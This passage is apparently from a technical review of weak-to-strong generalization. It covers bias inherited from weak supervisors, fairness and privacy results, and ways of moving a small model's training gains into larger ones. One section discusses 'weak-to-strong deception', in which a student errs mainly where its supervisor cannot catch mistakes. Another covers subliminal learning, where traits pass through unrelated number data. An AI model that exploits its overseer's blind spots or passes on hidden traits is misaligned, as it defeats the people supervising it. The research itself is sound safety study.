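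The early failures are not very surprising, because a 6.9B model at the start of its pretraining may be worse at the task than its 1B supervisor. Yao and colleagues also found that they could predict the student's success from how well a linear probe read the relevant property from the pretrained model's hidden states. On harmlessness, the probe's performance explained about 90% of the variation in student success across Pythia's checkpoints. But the students were also linear layers trained on frozen hidden states, so the two results measured nearly the same ability. The finding still suggests training a probe on a few true labels as a check before relying on weak ones.

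Yao and colleagues call pretraining essential, but they acknowledge that in other theoretical work, students surpass their supervisors without it. Their language model experiments cover only two kinds of preference data, not reasoning or code.

### Bias in the supervisor and in the data

The geometric account suggests that a student will inherit biases that follow features it represents well, such as a writer's sex, a text's style or a picture's background. A large language model can represent these features at least as well as a small one, so it can easily learn such biases.

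*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies biases that come from unbalanced data. If most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, a model may learn to judge the animal by its background. The exceptions, such as cows in deserts, are the minority group. The paper's theory depends on this group's share of the data with true labels that trains the supervisor ($\eta_\ell$) and its share of the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student ($\eta_u$).

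In the simplest case, where the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the bias adds an error proportional to $(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2$ for the supervisor and $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$ for the student, where $\eta_t$ is the minority's share of the test data. If $\eta_u = \eta_\ell$, the student's term is zero, so the student avoids the supervisor's bias even if both datasets are unbalanced. Suppose instead that the supervisor trains on 40% minority examples ($\eta_\ell = 0.4$), the student trains on 10% ($\eta_u = 0.1$), and the test data are balanced ($\eta_t = 0.5$). The supervisor's term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the student's is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, nine times as large. If the groups are different enough, the student does worse than its supervisor, no matter how many labels it has.

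Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the theory. When a supervisor had trained on badly unbalanced data, students trained on equally unbalanced unlabelled data outperformed it. Collecting more balanced data for the student reduced this gain. Liu and colleagues got better results by training the student a second time on only the examples where it was most confident, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less severely. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The students were linear layers on frozen image models, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

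### Fairness, robustness and privacy

The evidence on inherited flaws in language models comes from very small models. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, mostly used Pythia models with 14 million weights to supervise ones with 410 million. They first trained both models in the usual way, then added a term to the supervisor's training that encouraged a desired property, and finally added such a term to the training of both. For fairness, the term penalizes any link between a person's sex and the model's prediction of whether that person has a high income. The table shows whether the student did better than its supervisor on each property.

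| Property | Ordinary training | Extra term for the supervisor | Extra term for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness between men and women | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy on text in unfamiliar styles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy on text altered to fool the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeping training data private | No | No | No |

A fairer supervisor produced a fairer student, but the student was not fairer than its supervisor. Resistance to altered text followed a similar pattern. The extra term raised the supervisor's accuracy on such text from 71% to 78%, and the student also improved but stayed below 78%. The student surpassed its supervisor on both properties only when its own training included the extra term. That part of the gain therefore didn't come from the labels, and to get it, a developer must know which property to protect. In a further test with a 70-million-weight supervisor,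 the student no longer did better on altered text.

Privacy got worse for a different reason. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how often the models completed passages from emails in their training data word for word. With the extra term, the supervisor's rate was 14%. The student's rate was 44% when only the supervisor had the extra term and 26% when both did. The student didn't inherit this flaw, because it trained on different emails. Larger models memorize more of their training data, and training the supervisor carefully can't prevent that.

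### Failures outside the supervisor's knowledge

A student might also behave well where its supervisor could notice a mistake and badly elsewhere. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment* and study it by giving the student two conflicting goals. A weak supervisor teaches the student to prefer harmless responses, while the student also either gets a reward for some harmful choices or trains on extra examples about helpfulness.

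The second goal makes the student get some examples wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The *deception score* is the share of these new errors that are on examples the large model can answer and the small one can't. Yang and colleagues count a model as able to answer an example if it gives the right response a probability of at least 75% after training on true labels. If the conflict causes 100 new errors and 40 of them are on such examples, the score is 40%.

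Errors of this kind appeared in almost all the experiments, with models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. The score rose as the gap in ability between the two models widened. Training an intermediate model first and using it to teach the large one helped only a little.

The word "deception" suggests more than these experiments measure. The score records where the student's errors fall, not whether the student represents or exploits its supervisor's ignorance. A wider gap in ability also enlarges the region that only the large model knows, so a larger share of errors could fall there by chance, and the score doesn't correct for this. Such errors are a problem for an overseer whatever their cause, because the supervisor can't easily catch them. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) proposes a related measure that counts cases where the strong model is confidently wrong while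 the weak one is uncertain.

### Hidden traits in unrelated data

All the flaws so far affect the task that the labels describe. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can also pass on traits through training data unrelated to them, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the numbers. The copy also came to prefer owls. This worked mainly when both models started from the same weights.

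A simplified argument shows why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change $\Delta$. On any text, its outputs then differ from the starting model's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to the weights. A student at the starting point that trains to match these outputs under squared error takes a first step proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$. The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change is

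$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a steering vector. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's hidden states along a roughly constant vector, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's hidden states along a similar one. When Blank and colleagues removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. They argue that transfer between different models is weaker because the models represent concepts differently. Steering OLMo 3 7B along its own trait vectors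 made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same traits.

Later work shows that shared starting weights help but aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small models a preference for an animal, then trained student models on filtered numbers that the first models generated. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The table shows the share of students that chose the animal more often than every control did, and the typical rise in the animal's probability among those students.

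| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

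All these effects were statistically clear, but most were small unless the models were identical. Among OLMo models, starting weights mattered less than pretraining data. The median rise was 2.1 points when only the starting weights matched and 3.4 points when only the pretraining data matched.

The same gap appears in larger models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen2.5 7B model with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats as its favorite in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama 3.1 8B student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.

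Training a student on a teacher's probabilities, instead of only its text, makes transfer between models easier. When Tang and colleagues did this, the teacher's animal preference spread in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Pythia-160M passed it to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8B, so a small supervisor can influence a much larger student. The training texts contained no animal names, but much of the signal was in the higher probabilities the teacher gave to those names. When Tang and colleagues left the names out of the calculation, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

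Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it comes from LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, and that it disappears when all the weights are trained. But Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia-160M with all the weights trained. They tested only harmless preferences, mostly in very small models, so it is unclear how far their results apply to more serious traits.

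### Small models made from a large model's parts

Some small models that correct large ones are built partly from a large model's weights. Tian and colleagues took their calibration model's initial embeddings from Llama 2 7B Chat, and Zhu and colleagues copied the large model's first layer. Shared weights might make it easier for these small models to pass hidden traits to large models. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used a teacher built from part of its student.

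The risk arises only if a developer trains the large model on the small part's outputs. While the large model stays frozen, the small part can change its outputs, but the large model can't learn from them. The case for concern is strongest for the copied layer, because that system is the original model plus one extra layer, so its outputs depend on nearly the same weights. The simplified argument requires the whole network to match, and the calibration model has only three layers, so shared embeddings alone may have little effect.

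To test this directly, researchers could give two calibration models the same harmless preference, after initializing one with the large model's embeddings and the other with random embeddings. They would then train a separate copy of the large model on each calibration model's filtered outputs and compare how strongly the two copies acquired the preference.

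## Reusing a small model's training gains in a larger model

A large model that learns from a small model's answers can pick up the small model's limitations along with its knowledge. Several methods from 2026 try to avoid this by transferring only what training changed in the small model. Most of them take the log-ratio that proxy-tuning adds to a large model's logits and use it to update the large model's weights, so that the large model then runs without the small model.

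The main reason to reuse a small model's training gains is to save compute. During reinforcement learning, a model has to generate many long solutions, and a larger model takes longer to generate each one. Developers could instead run this training once on a small model and carry the improvement over to larger ones.

### Copying a teacher or copying its change

In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model gives its next-token probabilities at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on its own text, including its mistakes, but this training can at best make it a copy of the teacher.

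Suppose reinforcement learning raised a small model's probability for the correct next token from 20% to 60%, and a larger student already gives that token 90%. Copying the small model would lower the student's probability to 60%, while copying the change from training would raise it to about 98%. Training multiplied the small model's odds by six, from 1:4 to 3:2, and multiplying the student's odds of 9:1 by six gives 54:1.

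Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, found the same contrast in practice. Their teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a version of R1-Distill-1.5B improved by reinforcement learning. It scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, while the student, R1-Distill-7B, scored 56.7% before distillation. Plain distillation from JustRL-1.5B lowered the student's score to about 50%. Direct-OPD, which copies only the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model, raised it to 63.1%.

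### How Direct-OPD works

1. Reinforcement learning improves a small model on problems with known answers. The researchers keep the versions from before and after, $S^-$ and $S^+$.
2. The larger student writes solutions to mathematics problems, up to a limit of 2,048 tokens.
3. At each position, the program takes the student's 16 most likely next tokens. Both small models read the same text, and their log-ratio for each candidate token becomes that token's score.
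4. Training raises the student's probability for tokens with high scores and lowers it for tokens with low ones. A KL penalty of weight $\alpha$ keeps the student close to its starting point.

The log-ratio takes the place of a reward, so the student's own training needs no answer key. To keep the calculation simple, each score counts only towards the token it belongs to, and the program ignores how that token affects scores later in the answer. At each position, training therefore aims to maximize the average score minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the student's starting probabilities $p_L$. This is the same kind of problem as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and its solution is

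$$p^*(w) \propto p_L(w)\left(\frac{p_{S^+}(w)}{p_{S^-}(w)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

This is the proxy-tuning formula with a strength of $1/\alpha$. Suppose the student initially assigns 70% probability to token A and 30% to token B, and reinforcement learning tripled the small model's odds of B over A. The ideal student then assigns B 56% when $\alpha = 1$, but only 43% when $\alpha = 2$, because the penalty is stronger.

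A real student may not reach this solution, because the training is short and each update affects many contexts at once. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, tested how close it gets. They applied a slightly modified version of the formula to frozen models during generation and compared the results with students trained by Direct-OPD. For each of mathematics, code and instruction following, they used four versions of the small model from different stages of its training. The two approaches scored about the same in 11 of the 12 cases. A developer can therefore use the formula to choose a version of the small model before training the student.

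### What a 1.5B model taught larger ones

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over 32 attempts at each.

| Model | AIME 2024: before | AIME 2024: after | AIME 2025: before | AIME 2025: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Direct-OPD | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Direct-OPD | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
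| R1-Distill-7B, Direct-OPD | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |

The 4B and 7B students are the better test of weak supervision, because both outscored the trained teacher from the start. They gained 3 to 8 points, which is only one to two and a half problems per test, but the gains are consistent across both years. Qwen3-1.7B is a weaker test because it is barely larger than its teacher and started slightly behind it.

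Larger gains in the small model didn't bring clearly larger gains in the student. In a second pair of 1.5B models, reinforcement learning had added 10.7 points on AIME 2024, less than half of JustRL's gain. The log-ratio from that pair added 10.7 points to Qwen3-1.7B and 4.9 to R1-Distill-7B.

In Feng and colleagues' setup, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for the 1.5B model on 32 A100 graphics processors and about 320 hours for the 7B model. Transferring the small model's gains to the 7B model took another 4 hours on 8 processors. If both training runs used 32 processors, training the small model and transferring its gains took about 5,150 processor-hours, compared with about 10,240 for training the 7B model directly. The 7B model that received the transfer also scored higher than the one trained directly for the same number of steps.

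Feng and colleagues also compare the 4-hour transfer into Qwen3-1.7B with an earlier project that reached similar accuracy by training the model directly for at least a week on 32 processors. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train JustRL. The saving is large only when several student models reuse the same small pair.

### When the log-ratio misleads

The scores are informative only on text that the small models can evaluate. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on outputs capped at either 2,000 or 6,000 tokens. After 40 steps, its average score on the two AIME tests was 48.8% with the shorter outputs and 45.6% with the longer ones, up from about 42.6% before training. Yet the longer outputs moved the student's token choices further towards JustRL's. One plausible explanation is that the later parts of a long solution increasingly differ from what the small models would generate,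 so the log-ratios there are large but unreliable. Training on the shorter outputs also changed the student's behaviour well beyond the training length, in texts of about 16,000 tokens.

A weak KL penalty causes a similar problem, because it lets the student drift into text to which both small models assign low probability. As in proxy-tuning, the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large but unreliable. Yang and colleagues address this by modifying the formula so that the log-ratio can raise a token's probability only if at least one of the small models gives the token a certain minimum probability. The log-ratio can always lower a token's probability. In code, a 4B student did worse than its 1.7B teacher when guided by the original formula, but better than the teacher when guided by the modified one.

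If the penalty is too strong, however, the student barely changes. The best value of $\alpha$ differed between pairs of models, and the reward did not reliably indicate which value was best. In one pair, accuracy was lower when the average score was higher. A student can earn a high score by writing tokens that the two small models disagree about, even if those tokens don't help solve the problem. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust $\alpha$ during training, raising it by 1% when the average score is positive and lowering it by 1% when it is negative.

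The log-ratio also transfers flaws that the small model acquired in training. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model to follow instructions, its test score kept rising between steps 200 and 400, but its median answer shrank from 152 words to 22. They used the version from step 200. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a student model accurately learned what its teacher scored highly and, as a result, wrote overlong, repetitive answers.

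### Turning the change into a target

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces W2S-OPD, which uses the difference between two small models to build a better teacher. The method adds the difference in their logits to the logits of a frozen copy of the student, then trains the student on its own outputs to match the resulting probabilities. These probabilities are also Direct-OPD's ideal solution, so in theory both methods train the student toward the same result.

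The two small models don't have to be the same model before and after training. Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of difference between the small models, with Qwen3-8B as the student. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests and three programming tests.

| Model or method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B model after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
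| Student copying that 4B model | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| W2S-OPD: 4B model after minus before reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| W2S-OPD: 4B model minus 0.6B model | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| W2S-OPD: 4B model with a correct hint minus a wrong one | 18.4 | 58.7 |

Copying the change worked better than copying the 4B model itself in both subjects, and in mathematics the student ended up better than its teacher. The teacher was smaller, but after its training it was far better at mathematics than the student was before copying.

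The last two rows are closer to real weak supervision, since every model involved started out weaker than the student. Their gains are mostly small. The largest is 6 points in mathematics, from the difference between the 4B and 0.6B models, and nearly half of that gain comes from one of the four tests.

The transfer may also have worked mainly by restoring the student's existing ability to reason at length. Yu and colleagues turned off the Qwen3 models' built-in thinking mode, and the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 21.6% on AIME 2024. The same model scored 72.5% in Feng and colleagues' tests, apparently with thinking on. The 8B student reached 68.9% after W2S-OPD, which is still below the 4B model's score in Feng and colleagues' tests.

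Yu and colleagues trained on outputs of up to 16,384 tokens, so the 2,000-token limit that suited Direct-OPD isn't a general rule. Their small and large models came from the same family, which may have kept the log-ratios reliable over longer outputs. Each training step took 20% longer than with plain distillation because three frozen models, rather than one, process the student's text.

### Other groups' results conflict

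Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Waypoint-OPD*, tested Direct-OPD with a Qwen3-4B teacher and three larger students. Here too, the teacher had learned to reason with its thinking mode off. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. The trained teacher averaged 56.1%.

| Student | Before | Copying the teacher | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
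| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |

Direct-OPD beat copying for every student, and did so in code as well. Waypoint-OPD, Hou and colleagues' own method, adds a version of the small model saved halfway through its training. It gives weight to the log-ratio only where the early and late halves of training pushed the small model's preferences in similar directions. If each half doubled the odds of one token over another, the halves agree, and the overall factor is 4. If the early half multiplied the odds by 16 and the late half divided them by 4, the overall factor is also 4, but the method discards it because the halves disagree. Randomly shuffling these weights between positions lowered the 8B student's average from 56.1% to 51.2%, so their placement matters.

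Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, got the opposite result for Direct-OPD. They used 4B teachers and 8B students on AIME 2024, logic puzzles and string manipulation, and averaged the scores over training. Direct-OPD scored 37.8%, lower than ordinary reinforcement learning on the student with no teacher (45.4%), copying the teacher (45.7%) and W2S-OPD (49.2%).

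They took the settings for Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD from the original papers, and they note that both methods are sensitive to the strength of the transferred change. Feng and colleagues found that the best KL penalty depends on the pair of models, so unsuitable settings could explain the poor result. But a method that needs new settings for each pair is harder to rely on, especially when there are no known answers to tune them against.

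Park and colleagues' own method, OPRD, scored 60.8%. It runs reinforcement learning on the large student and uses the small model's change only to speed this up. Let $g$ be the update that reinforcement learning would make to the student's logits, and $d$ the direction of the small model's change, scaled to length 1. The new update is

$$g' = g + \lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $d = (1, 0)$, an update of (2, 1) becomes (3, 1). An update of (−2, 1) becomes (−3, 1), so the student also moves away from the small model faster when correct answers favour that direction. If $g$ is zero, the small model has no effect, so it can't pull the student towards its own errors without support from the answer checker. The method still requires reinforcement learning on the large model, which Direct-OPD was meant to avoid, although OPRD matched the teacher with 33–67% fewer updates than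 ordinary reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues found a less compute-intensive way to use an answer checker. They generate answers with the frozen models and the modified formula, keep those that pass the check, and fine-tune the student on them. A 4B student trained this way on mathematics, code and instruction following averaged 47.1%, compared with 44.7% for Direct-OPD. Generating the answers and training the student took 14.8 processor-hours instead of 108.4. The same 1.7B pair also helped a 14B student, raising its average on three mathematics competitions from 25.9% to 41.6%. Fine-tuning the 14B student on its own correct answers raised the average only to 32.6%.

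### Taking turns in a chain of thought

All these methods need the large model's weights. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large model frozen and transfers the small model's training through text. Two copies of a small model first take turns extending one chain of reasoning, in chunks of up to 256 tokens in the experiments with Qwen models. One copy stays frozen and writes the final answer. Reinforcement learning trains the other, based on whether that answer is right, to write reasoning that helps the frozen copy. A larger model then replaces the frozen copy, with no further training.

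The table shows how Qwen3-4B did with different 1.7B partners on 128 questions in each subject.

| Partner | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Untrained | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Trained with Allspark | 96.1 | 82.8 |

With the Allspark partner, the 4B model answered one fewer mathematics problem and two more reasoning problems correctly, so the partner made no clear difference overall, but it avoided the damage that the other partners caused. Training the small model to solve problems alone made it a worse partner in mathematics than it had been without training.

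The gains were larger with bigger models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Liang and colleagues trained Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion weights, and paired it with Inkling, which has 975 billion. The pair's best score was 81.6%, compared with 78.1% for Inkling alone, but that difference of 10 correct attempts in 288 could be due to chance. Because the models exchange only text, Inkling-Small could also work with models from other developers. It raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points and that of Nemotron 3 Ultra by 5.2 or 17.7 points, depending on how much reasoning Nemotron was set to do.

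Part of these larger gains may come from the procedure, because the program stopped the paired models at their reasoning limit and asked for an answer, whereas a model working alone had to finish without this prompt. Liang and colleagues also didn't test an untrained Inkling-Small as a partner at this scale, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. Both models must run for every question, and a program must be able to interrupt and resume the larger model's reasoning.

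### Modest size gaps and checkable answers

In most of these experiments, the student is two to five times as large as the teacher. The largest ratio is about eight, between Yang and colleagues' 14B student and 1.7B teacher. VERS moved a steering direction into a model about 140 times as large as the one it came from. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which changes are useful, whether they transfer between models of different ability, and when the benefits disappear.

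Nearly all the tasks also have answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning on the small model depends on those checks, so the supervision comes from an answer key, and the small model only transfers it. When a large model is trained on weak labels, by contrast, the small model's predictions replace the answer key. Human ratings could replace the checks on tasks without known answers, but the log-ratio would then transfer the raters' mistakes too. Yu and colleagues needed no answer key to transfer the difference between their 4B and 0.6B models, but they measured the benefit only on tests with known answers.
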